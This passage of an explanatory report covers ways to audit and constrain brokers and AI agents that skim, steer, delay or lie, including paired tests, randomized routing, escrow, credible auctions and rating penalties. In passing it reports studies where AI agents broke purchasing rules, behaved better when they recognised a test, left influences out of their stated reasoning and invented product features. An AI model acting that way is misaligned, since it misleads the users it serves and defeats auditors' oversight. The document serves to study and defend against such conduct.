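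Used lathes have no published price. An investigator could use recent sales of similar machines, but differences in condition would make the comparison less precise. If the same broker handled most of those sales, the reference price would already include the broker's rent.

It is even harder to find a reference for judging advice. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven models against buyers' stated requirements for the drivetrain or transmission. They could determine whether the car met the requirement in only 390 cases, and it did in 356 and did not in 34. They also compared the models' choices with cars that people had suggested online for the same requests. When the two differed, six models that saw both options without knowing their source consistently preferred the online suggestion in only 2 to 7 percent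 of cases. A model may favour its own kind of answer, but several cars can also suit the same buyer, so an assistant's disagreement with a human adviser does not by itself show that it steered the buyer.

### Changing only the commission

A paired test can detect a commission's influence even when the tester doesn't know which product is better. Suppose a tester shows an assistant two lathes of similar quality and price. In one version of the request, the assistant's operator earns a commission of 20 on lathe A and nothing on lathe B. In the other version, the commissions are swapped. The tester runs both versions many times and counts how often the assistant recommends A. If the commission has no influence, that rate should be the same in both versions.

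The tester also has to vary which lathe comes first, because models tend to pick the first option listed. The test should cover the whole conversation, since an assistant can steer a user just by the questions it asks, as Li showed.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a test of this kind for travel agents. A simulated traveller considered the same trip twice, once after a message from a model told to maximize commission and once after a bare factual description. In 143 such pairs, a traveller running on a Qwen model accepted the trip only after the sales message in 12 cases and only after the factual description in 1. The sales message therefore raised acceptance by a net 11 trips, or 7.7 percentage points.

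Pairs in which the traveller made the same decision both times give no evidence about the direction of any effect. If the messages made no difference, each of the other 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3 percent of the time.

With a Llama model as the traveller, the split was 5 to 0. Chance produces a unanimous split of five about 6 percent of the time, so five disagreements were too few to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Liu later expanded the sample to 270 pairs and got a split of 8 to 0. Chance would produce a unanimous split of eight 0.8 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than a planned test of the same size, because Liu added the data after an inconclusive result.

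Liu's factual description removed the sales language as well as the commission motive, so the test cannot separate the effect of a commission from that of ordinary salesmanship. The travellers were simulated, and Liu chose cases where they were nearly undecided, so the 7.7 points are not an estimate of how often a real agency misleads its customers.

#### Putting a price on the bias

Counting how often a model chooses a product can conceal how strong the model's bias is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to choose between two closely matched products, one with an added sales claim. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

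At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. It almost always chose headphones with a neutral extra sentence too. But the best-seller claim offset a 13 percent higher price, and the neutral sentence only 2 percent. The researchers put each product first equally often to offset models' tendency to choose the first option. A model that always chose the first option would therefore split its choices evenly, so an even split does not always mean that the higher price has offset the claim.

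The study tested sellers' claims, but the same method could measure the effect of a commission. Suppose two lathes are identical, but only one pays a commission. If an assistant recommended that one until it cost 12 percent more than the other, priced at 80, the bias could cost the user up to 9.60. The tester would also have to check how strongly the assistant responds to price in general. One small model, Nova Micro, kept choosing the promoted product at more than twice the price, mainly because it barely responded to price.

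The largest obstacle for outsiders is that they usually cannot change who pays the operator. Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could check this by running the same requests with and without an advertiser's contract. An outsider could only compare accounts that show advertisements with accounts that don't, and the two might differ in other ways, such as the model they use.

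### Sending some deals another way

A company that suspects its purchasing agent can randomly decide, before each purchase, whether the agent handles the deal or an employee contacts the supplier directly. The company then compares the average prices from the two groups. Without random assignment, the agent might get the harder purchases and look expensive for that reason.

The comparison has to include the agent's fee, the employee's time and the quality of the goods. If the agent's orders cost 2 percent more but save work worth 3 percent, the company is still better off using it. This test is impossible with a critical intermediary, since by definition no other route exists.

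Businesses already run similar experiments. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) used 150,000 randomized stock trades to compare wholesalers serving the same broker. They calculated that choosing wholesalers on past performance would cut trading costs by 34 percent, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), live websites randomly assigned visitors to different AI sales agents, and auditors reviewed samples of the conversations without knowing which agent had taken part. Both studies show that random assignment is practical in real markets, though neither bypassed intermediaries altogether.

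#### How many deals a test needs

Suppose an agent adds 2 percent to every price, and prices for comparable purchases have a standard deviation of 10 percent. The company wants a test that an honest agent would fail only 5 percent of the time (5 percent significance) and that would detect a skim of this size 80 percent of the time (80 percent power).

If σ is the standard deviation and each route handles *n* deals, the difference between the two average prices has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80 percent of the time, the true skim, δ, has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

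*n* = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

Here σ/δ is 5, so the company needs about 390 deals on each route. Halving the skim quadruples the number.

| Size of the skim | Deals needed on each route |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 5% | 63 |
| 2% | 390 |
| 1% | 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 157,000 |

Someone who makes one purchase a week would need 15 years to detect the 2 percent skim. With 20 purchases on each route, they would have about a 10 percent chance of getting a significant result, barely higher than the 5 percent chance if the agent were honest. A regulator that could randomize the purchases of 1,000 such people would have enough data within a week.

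The regulator also has more reason to look for small skims. WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022) reports the researchers' estimate that each hundredth of a percentage point in trading costs adds up to $2.8 billion a year for American retail investors. A hundredth of a percentage point is 80 cents on an average trade of $8,000.

However, a regulator that tests many agents will get false alarms. Among 100 honest agents, about five would show a significant difference by chance, and roughly half of those differences would be in the direction of a skim. A second test on new deals would clear most of these agents.

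An agent can also skim unevenly. If it added 20 percent to one deal in ten and nothing to the rest, the average markup would still be 2 percent, but prices on its route would vary more, so the test would need about 460 deals on each route. A positive result would not show which customers had paid the markup.

Comparing prices for the same purchase on both routes can greatly reduce these sample sizes, because much of the variation in price comes from differences between purchases. If the two prices for each purchase had a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs would be enough. A company can request two quotes for the same part, though it will usually buy only one.

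#### Whether people notice without a test

Project Deal included a hidden comparison that shows how little people may notice. Anthropic ran four copies of its office marketplace at once. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku represented the same seller, with the same buyer both times.

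Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

People with weaker agents therefore showed no clear sign of noticing their disadvantage, although 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference. The price differences may slightly overstate the effect of better bargaining, because Opus agents might also have found better opportunities. The money in this experiment went to other participants and not to an intermediary, but a skim of the same size would have been just as hard to notice. Together with the Uber drivers who greatly overestimated the company's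 take, this suggests that complaints are a poor measure of skimming, because people can miss it or overestimate it.

### Checking who gains from delays

Timestamps can reveal stalling. If the buyer's system records when it sent an offer and the seller's system records when the offer arrived, the difference is how long the broker held it. An offer sent on Monday that arrives on Thursday needs an explanation, and an offer that never arrives needs one even more. The traders should keep these records themselves, since a broker could alter its own.

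A long delay may be innocent, so the investigator has to check whether delays and rejections favour the broker. Suppose a broker rejects 40 deals for "technical reasons" after clients accept its quotes. If the market price was equally likely to move for or against the broker while it held the orders, real technical faults should be split about evenly between the two cases. If 28 rejections followed moves against the broker and 12 followed moves in its favour, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The one-sided use of last look in currency dealing would leave this pattern.

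Small delays by an AI agent are harder to find because its response times vary. If their standard deviation is five seconds, a deliberate one-second pause is one-fifth of that, the same ratio as a 2 percent skim to a 10 percent variation in prices. The investigator would again need about 390 deals in which waiting helped the agent and 390 in which it did not.

Offers on expensive machines may take longer to check and may also be the ones where delay is most profitable, so delay alone doesn't show that an agent is stalling. A tester can control for this by submitting matched offers, half from sellers who mention an end-of-month deadline and half from sellers who don't. If the agent consistently takes longer to pass on the offers that mention a deadline, the difficulty of the work is unlikely to be the reason.

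### Asking the same agent twice

A tester can give the same request to fresh copies of an AI agent as often as needed, whereas a human estate agent asked to advise the same client twice would remember the first meeting. But the AI agent's answers vary even when the request is identical.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured this variation in September 2026. They took 117 real requests for product advice, such as which phone to buy, from published collections of chatbot conversations. They submitted each request three times to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to OpenAI's and Google's developer APIs, and to Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview. This produced 1,536 responses.

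The table covers the three consumer products. The last column shows how much repeated answers to the same request overlap, calculated as the number of products that two answers share divided by the number of distinct products across both.

| Consumer product | Stated a personal preference | Called a product the best | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79% | 73% | 18% |
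| Gemini | 7% | 43% | 29% |
| AI Overviews | 2% | 48% | 42% |

ChatGPT was the most likely to present its choice as a personal recommendation, but its choices were the least consistent. The true overlaps are somewhat higher than reported, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

In a paired test, a different answer to the second version may therefore have nothing to do with the commission. If a commission raised the chance of a recommendation from 20 to 30 percent, a tester would need about 290 answers to each version to detect the effect reliably. Asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the tests by Maier and colleagues, so a shopper could ask the same question with and without requesting a table and see whether the advice changes. A change would be a reason for caution but not proof of steering,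 because the answer might have changed anyway.

The audit also suggests that testers should use the product consumers see. On average, the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12 percent of the websites they cited, and those of Gemini shared 15 percent, even though the researchers sent each developer request less than a second after capturing the consumer answer. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from the models, the search systems or something else.

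Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not vary or measure commissions, so their results are not evidence of steering. The study covered general requests for physical products, made by logged-out users in the Netherlands. AI Overviews appeared in usable form in only 134 of 351 searches. Three repetitions are enough to show that answers vary, but not to capture everything a system might recommend.

### When the agent recognizes a test

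An agent may behave well in a test because it has recognized that it is being tested. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tried to avoid this by giving 12 models the role of a purchasing assistant in an ordinary-looking workplace chat. A regulation required large purchases to come from certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across the models.

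A model may recognize a test purchase even when the request is worded realistically. An auditor could reuse genuine customer requests, mix them into normal traffic and compare the results with records of real deals. If an agent took 8 percent on test purchases and 12 percent on similar real ones, the gap would be a stronger warning than either number alone. The operator could also recognize the auditor's account and treat it better, so the auditor has to hide the test from both the operator and the model.

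#### What the reasoning text can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, leaving evidence that a human broker rarely would. Okamoto and colleagues found that the agent's stated reasons mentioned the rule in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, so an auditor who searched those reasons for the rule would have found most of the violations. The share of violations in which the agent never mentioned the rule ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 percent by model, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four that broke the rule least.

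Other influences are much less visible. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models failed to mention about 80 percent of the influences researchers had planted in their prompts. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Warning them that hidden influences would be flagged improved reporting by only 6 percentage points.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers reordered answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option and justified it in detail, even when it was wrong, but never mentioned the order. Those models are old, but an assistant could similarly recommend a sponsored lathe for its sturdy frame without mentioning the sponsorship.

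The 96 percent and 80 percent figures are compatible because they measure different things. A purchasing agent has an obvious reason to discuss a rule it has to apply, but it can mention the rule without giving its real motive for breaking it. In its reasoning, the agent might also mention a commission written into its instructions, but it might not mention a preference for well-paying suppliers that it picked up in training.

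Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a commission influenced an agent's recommendation. If 80 percent of such influences go unmentioned in the agent's reasoning, then finding no mention of the commission should lower the auditor's estimate only to 44 percent. A written plan to exploit someone, such as Fable 5's description of making a rival dependent on its supplies, is much better evidence, though the plan still has to match what the agent did.

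### Deals that never happened

A failed deal leaves no receipts to match and no price to compare with a reference. Schwarz and colleagues had to place their own orders partly because a price exists only after a trade. Drivers working with the *FairFare* researchers suspected that Uber's bonus offers were misleading, but the offers disappeared from their screens within 15 to 30 seconds, too quickly to record safely while driving. *FairFare* instead measured completed rides and left out cancelled ones.

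Looking only at completed sales can make a greedier broker seem better. Suppose ten possible sales have a surplus of 40 each and another ten have a surplus of 15 each. A broker that takes 8 per sale completes all 20 and leaves the traders 390 in total, or 19.5 per sale. A broker that takes 20 per sale completes only the first ten and leaves the traders 200 in total, or 20 per sale. An auditor who compared only the average gain per completed sale would prefer the second broker, although it leaves the traders with about half as much in total.

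An auditor can account for failed deals by counting every request and dividing the gains by requests instead of sales. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic could detect this difference only because it ran the same participants through parallel markets. Outside such an experiment, an auditor would need to assign requests to routes at random and record failed attempts. Detecting a fall in the completion rate from 50 to 45 percent would take about 1,560 requests on each route.

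Even a complete request log misses people who never made a request. A merchant may decide not to rebuild its systems if it expects a shopping agent to raise its commission afterwards. The agent's records would then show no delay, no rejection and no unusual fee.

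## Which contracts and trading rules prevent it?

A merchant that fears its broker will raise the commission later needs protection before it pays to rebuild its systems, because an audit afterwards comes too late. Contracts and trading rules can provide some of that protection, starting with how the broker gets paid.

### What each fee rewards

Suppose a buyer who values a lathe at 100 hires a broker to find one. The broker can buy lathe A today for 80. If it waits a week, the owner will accept 70, but there is a 5 percent chance that someone else buys the lathe first and the buyer gets nothing. The extra week's work costs the broker 0.50. The broker could also recommend lathe B, which is no better and costs 90. The table shows what the broker expects to earn under four fees, each of which pays the broker 8 for buying lathe A today.

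| Fee | A today | A in a week | B today | What the fee rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 8, whatever happens | 8 | 7.50 | 8 | Rushing, slightly |
| 10% of the price | 8 | 6.15 | 9 | Rushing and steering |
| 40% of the saving below 100 | 8 | 10.90 | 4 | Stalling |
| Fixed spread of 8 added to the seller's price | 8 | 7.10 | 8 | Rushing |

The buyer should wait if a week without the lathe costs 2, but buy today if it costs 15. None of the four fees depends on this cost, so the broker makes the same choice in both cases, either rushing the first purchase or stalling the second. A contract could correct the savings fee by also charging the broker 40 percent of the buyer's delay cost. Waiting would then earn the broker 10.10 when the delay costs 2 and 4.90 when it costs 15, so it would choose correctly both times. But the buyer would have to tell the broker how urgent the purchase is, and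 a disloyal broker could pass that on to the seller.

Each fee has other weaknesses. A broker on a flat fee is paid even if it does nothing, and a secret payment of 1 from the owner of lathe B would make steering worthwhile. A broker paid a share of the savings gains by exaggerating the usual price. If it convinces the buyer that lathes normally cost 120, its fee for lathe A doubles to 16. A fixed spread works only if the buyer can check what the seller received. Otherwise the broker can pay 80, claim to have paid 85 and keep 13.

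Paying a supplier a percentage of what buyers pay can also encourage it to hold back capacity. Suppose two buyers bid 10 and 6 for one unit of computing capacity each, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. If the supplier offers two units, both buyers win and the price is zero because there is no losing bid. If it claims to have only one, the higher bidder pays 6. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a supplier who receives any share of such payments will sometimes gain by understating its capacity. A different payment formula removes the incentive, but only if the market knows the supplier's costs.

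### Deadlines, escrow and automatic release

Stalling works when the trade cannot proceed until the broker acts. Suppose the buyer has paid the broker 90 and the seller has delivered the lathe. The broker can withhold the money and offer to pay the seller at once in return for a discount of 5. With escrow, the broker cannot delay payment, because a third party or a program holds the money and releases it when someone proves delivery.

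*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a strict form of this for AI agents. The agent works inside a program that controls its access to bookings and payments. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the program checks the proof before allowing the action.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits travel spending to €2,000, requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and puts the agency's €300 fee in escrow. Once the agent proves it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the program releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

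The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The program refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating. An AI model that both sides chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, which does not qualify, and gives the same score if asked again. The program keeps the agent from steering the booking to this hotel without needing to detect the commission.

However, the contract protects the family only as far as its terms go. If two hotels were both rated 8 and the more expensive one paid a commission, the agent could book that one as long as the trip stayed within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing formal terms that capture what people want takes substantial work, although templates could help with common purchases.

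#### Who benefits when time runs out

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) sets three deadlines for purchases by AI agents. The seller must confirm the order by one deadline. After another, the buyer can reclaim the money from escrow without anyone's consent. The third is when the seller's own system stops reserving the item. The protocol leaves enough time between the confirmation and refund deadlines for the payment to go through. Otherwise, a seller could issue a ticket at 11:59 and the buyer could reclaim the money at noon, before the payment instruction arrived. The protocol is a draft and has no measured results yet.

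An automatic refund protects the buyer if the operator fails to release the money, but it can leave the seller unpaid. In this design, the operator tells the escrow to pay once it has evidence of delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues assume that the operator may delay but will not invent evidence. If the operator waits until the buyer can reclaim the money, a seller who has already issued a ticket could lose the payment. The operator could therefore demand a share of the payment for acting in time. The three designers work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version.

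*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the opposite default, in which a task counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. This prevents a client from withholding payment by staying silent. A client who challenges must post a bond equal to the agent's. Suppose a defect costs the client 30, the bond is 90, the loser forfeits its bond, and a successful challenge recovers only the 30. A wronged client should then challenge only if the adjudicators are right more than 75 percent of the time. An agent could exploit this by keeping each defect too small to be worth disputing.

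Many tasks also need someone to judge whether the work is good enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that a provider could bribe this evaluator or secretly control it. Attackers could also create many false evaluators to make it more likely that one of theirs is selected. If payment requires the evaluator's approval, the evaluator is itself a critical intermediary and could demand a share of the payment even if the work is perfect.

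Collateral can help when an agent handles a client's money. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the agent must post collateral before it receives the money for the task. If the collateral is worth at least as much as that money, the agent gains nothing by disappearing with it. But even an honest agent then needs as much capital as the money it handles.

A similar deposit could reduce hold-up. A shopping agent's operator could deposit 8, the cost of the merchant's rebuild, and forfeit it to the merchant if the operator raised its commission within two years. In that case, the merchant would recover its investment. The operator could still show the merchant's products to fewer customers, unless the contract also covered that.

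Software could also enforce the non-renegotiable option that protected sellers in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, provided the option's price met the conditions described earlier. But the software can only block a second offer made through its own system, so the two companies could still make a new agreement elsewhere.

### Auctions the operator can manipulate

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

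Suppose two buyers bid 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6. Instead, the auctioneer claims that someone else bid 9, charges the winner 9, pays the seller 6 and keeps 3. The winner cannot disprove the rival bid. The losing bidder knows only that 6 was too low, and the seller receives the price that the real bids would have produced.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies which trading rules remove the incentive for this kind of cheating. A mechanism is credible if the operator cannot gain by breaking its rules in any way that leaves each participant with an innocent explanation for what they saw.

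The problem also arises outside auctions. In one of Akbarpour and Li's examples, a broker on a 10 percent commission passes a seller's price to a buyer. If the seller asks for 70 and the broker quotes 90, the broker earns an extra 20 on top of its commission of 7. They also cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

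Their main result is that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can have any two of the following properties, but not all three.

| Auction | Needs only one round | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and that only the winner pays.

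In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so inventing a rival cannot raise the price. But bidders then have to guess how far below their true value to bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, each should bid half their true value.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. When the second bidder leaves at 6, the auctioneer could invent a rival and raise the price to 9. But the auctioneer does not know that the remaining bidder would pay 10. Values go up to 12, so there is an even chance that this bidder would leave before the price reached 9. Inventing a rival would therefore bring in 4.50 on average, instead of a certain 6.

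Ascending auctions take many rounds, so they are impractical for advertising sales that must finish within milliseconds. Bidders also lose this protection if the auctioneer already knows the most they would pay, as an AI assistant might from an earlier conversation.

#### When the price changes after the bid

A first-price auction can also fail if the auctioneer can return with another offer. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) points out that a platform can infer a bidder's value from their bid. If bidders offer half their value, a bid of 5 reveals a value of 10. The platform could then offer the item for 9.90, perhaps through another account, and the bidder would still gain by accepting.

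Sornwanee shows that when there is only one buyer, a platform that cannot commit to a pricing rule charges the same price whatever the buyer tells it, because the buyer would always give the answer that led to the lowest price. This result assumes that the buyer understands the platform's incentives. A user who answers a shopping assistant's questions truthfully, without expecting the answers to affect the price, has less protection.

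Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) find another exception in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. If only the seller knows their cost, the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is no longer credible, but an ascending auction can be.

#### Sealed envelopes and hidden rules

A cryptographic commitment fixes a bid without revealing it, and when the bidder later reveals the bid, everyone can check that it has not changed. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses these commitments to make a second-price auction credible. In the first round, bidders send their commitments to the auctioneer, who forwards them to everyone. In the second round, bidders reveal their bids, and the auctioneer forwards those too.

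The auctioneer could still submit a fake envelope containing 9. With real bids of 10 and 6, opening it would raise the price from 6 to 9. If the highest real bid were 8, the auctioneer would leave the fake envelope closed to avoid losing the sale. In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who fails to open an envelope must therefore pay a fine to the winning bidder. An auctioneer who submits a fake bid then risks having to either pay the fine or lose the sale.

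A large enough fine provably makes cheating unprofitable for the auctioneer if very high values are sufficiently rare among bidders. The auction is then credible, rewards honest bidding and maximizes revenue in two rounds. For some distributions with more extreme values, no fine is large enough. The auctioneer's fake bidders would not pay a fine voluntarily, so a third party would have to hold a deposit from every bidder.

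*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) uses a public channel instead, which makes it harder for an auctioneer to tell different bidders different things. Lovén and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated markets for AI services. Their checks caught every kind of altered message covered by their proof, but when they stopped checking who was entitled to bid, the system accepted an invented bidder. Invented bidders raised the operator's revenue by 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the market's total value, while small changes to payments raised it by no more than about 0.02 percent. Markets for AI agents therefore need a reliable way to identify who is behind each bidder, since an operator can create new agents at almost no cost.

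Some operators want to keep their rules secret, for instance because a minimum price would reveal their costs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the right to publish one of his poems. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

Their solution replaces the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator fixes a hidden rule and proves that the rule has certain properties, such as making honest reports the best choice. After the sale, the operator proves that the outcome followed from that rule. The method relies on standard assumptions about which calculations are too hard for any computer.

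The proof covers only the properties the operator agreed to demonstrate. A hidden rule could still give the operator most of the surplus, or calculate a price correctly from an invented bid. Cryptography also doesn't remove the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, so some worthwhile deals between a buyer and a seller will still fail without a subsidy.

Another approach is to remove the operator's motive. Lovén and colleagues show that an operator that receives none of the payments has no reason to manipulate them, provided several other conditions hold. This protection fails if the operator has any ownership stake in a business that receives them. The market also has to fund the operator in some other way.

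### Checking messages between agents

Standards such as Google's Agent2Agent specify how AI agents exchange messages, but don't ensure that their negotiations are fair or efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds a program between the agents that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation. If a message breaks a rule, for example by revealing a sealed bid early or changing the deadline, the program rejects it and returns it to the sender. It flags but still delivers valid messages that look suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one.

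They tested the program on two small Llama models. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Total value is highest when each agent gets all of its preferred good, and an equal split of both goods achieves 75 percent of that. The table covers 30 negotiations per model in each condition.

| Model | Condition | Average share of the best total | Standard deviation |
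|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules, no checks | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and checks | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules, no checks | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and checks | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Every negotiation in the table reached agreement. The checks made the smaller model's results much more consistent but barely improved their average. The larger model's standard deviation fell so slightly that the drop could be due to chance.

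The same models also took part in second-price auctions, where the bidders' values were 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value always won. The Llama 4 Scout bidder offered 90 in all 30 auctions, but the Llama 3.1 bidder did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Against a closer rival, bids that differed from its value could have made it lose a worthwhile purchase or pay more than the item was worth. An AI agent therefore may not act honestly even when the rules make honesty its best strategy.

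Albayaydh and Zhao note that the program cannot detect manipulation that stays within the rules. If a broker falsely reports that the seller wants 90, its message can have the correct format, arrive on time and pass every check. The checks may also slow negotiations, but Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure this. Whoever runs the program can see both sides' offers, so both sides have to trust another intermediary.

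### Making dishonesty cost sales

A marketplace can penalize dishonest agents afterward, but it usually has to rely on complaints because it can't verify every claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a penalty and tested it on AI agents that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the agents invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, despite instructions to be honest.

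The penalty lowers a seller's rating by

*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The platform forgives complaints up to the threshold τ because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, since buyers examine their claims less carefully and their lies lead to fewer complaints.

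In the experiments, τ was about 7.5 percent and λ about 3.6. If 17.5 percent of buyers complained, a seller with the top rating would lose 0.46*c*, and one with half that rating would lose 0.28*c*.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89 to 96 percent under five alternatives that penalized sellers. The penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied, but it protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales.

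The agents became more honest when a drop in their rating also came with a note to reconsider their recent changes. The note did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the agents' memory, the rate of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial ones. A platform could not force sellers to add this note to agents they run themselves, but a seller that wants to recover lost sales would have a reason to add it.

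A seller might try to keep its lying just below the threshold. Agents told to do this lied far too much and lost their ratings. A seller that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2 percent of buyers without penalty, or about 9 percent if only 30 percent of misled buyers complained.

The larger weakness of using ratings to police brokers is that people complain only about what they notice. A broker that skims amounts as small as the price differences that went unnoticed in Project Deal might never get a lower rating for it.

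### When to tell your own agent the truth

Users must also decide how much to tell an agent that acts for them. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) compares what an agent achieves after the user's honest report with the best it could have achieved after any report, true or false. The difference is the most the user could gain by lying to the agent. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the agent already does the best it can for an honest user.

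Suppose an assistant secretly tells the seller the highest price its user says they would pay, and the seller charges that price. A user who would pay 100 for a lathe, and says so, pays 100 and gains nothing. If the user claims a limit of 65 instead, the seller, whose cost is 60, still accepts, and the user gains 35. The most the user could gain by lying is almost 40, by claiming a limit just above 60. This maximum gain measures how badly the assistant serves an honest user.

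Restricting what a loyal agent does can give its client a reason to lie to it. Dube had 25 language models bid for a client in a first-price auction, against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If the item is worth 200 to the client, the best bid is 100. Dube then reduced the part of each bid above 40 by 60 percent, which turned 100 into 64. The client could claim that the item was worth 380, so that the agent would bid 190 and the reduction would bring the bid back to 100. This would raise the client's expected profit from about 29 to 33.

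For all 25 models, clients did better on average by exaggerating, typically claiming 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. Dube imposed the limit for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that existing assistants have this problem.

Dube proves that a restriction cannot have all three of these features at once:

- It keeps the agent from taking the best available action after an honest report.
- It leaves that action within reach of a false report.
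- It still makes honesty the user's best choice.

The way to preserve honesty is to let the agent choose the best action the restriction allows. When five models picked a bid from a menu of permitted bids, honest reporting was best for four of them.

A user could check an assistant by giving fresh copies of it different budgets and comparing the offers. If a lower stated budget consistently produced a better price for the same lathe, the assistant or the seller would be using the user's true budget to charge more. But an assistant can be disloyal even when lying to it brings no gain. For example, it could serve the user badly by recommending the sponsor's lathe whatever the user says. Dube describes certifying an agent's loyalty as an open problem.

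### Testing the remedies against three brokers

Suppose one broker lies about prices, bids or completed work, another tells the truth but delays offers and payments, and a third does neither but asks only the questions that favour its sponsor, like the headphone assistant in Li's example. The table shows how far each remedy would restrain each broker.

| Remedy | Lies | Delays | Chooses the questions |
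|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Removes some motives, but not if the broker handles the money | Removes the reward for waiting | Fails if a sponsor also pays |
| Escrow with a deadline | Works if the proof of delivery is reliable | Limits how long money can be stuck | No effect |
| Credible auction | Makes invented bids unprofitable | Does not stop delays before the auction | No effect |
| Message checks | Miss plausible lies | Can enforce deadlines | No effect |
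| Reputation penalty | Works if customers find out | Works if customers notice | Fails because customers see nothing wrong |
| Comparing true and false reports | Can expose a leaked limit | Little effect | Works only if the tester knows the user's real preferences |

None of these remedies reliably constrains a broker that only chooses the questions. A flat fee would help if it were the broker's only income, but a free shopping assistant may depend on sponsors.

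Dube's measure comes closest. In Li's example, the shopper who cared mainly about sound truthfully ranked comfort above battery life and got the sponsor's headphones. Falsely ranking battery life above comfort would probably have led to the better-sounding, cheaper pair, so this shopper would have gained by lying. But the shopper would have to know which headphones were better to choose the useful lie, and then would not need the assistant.

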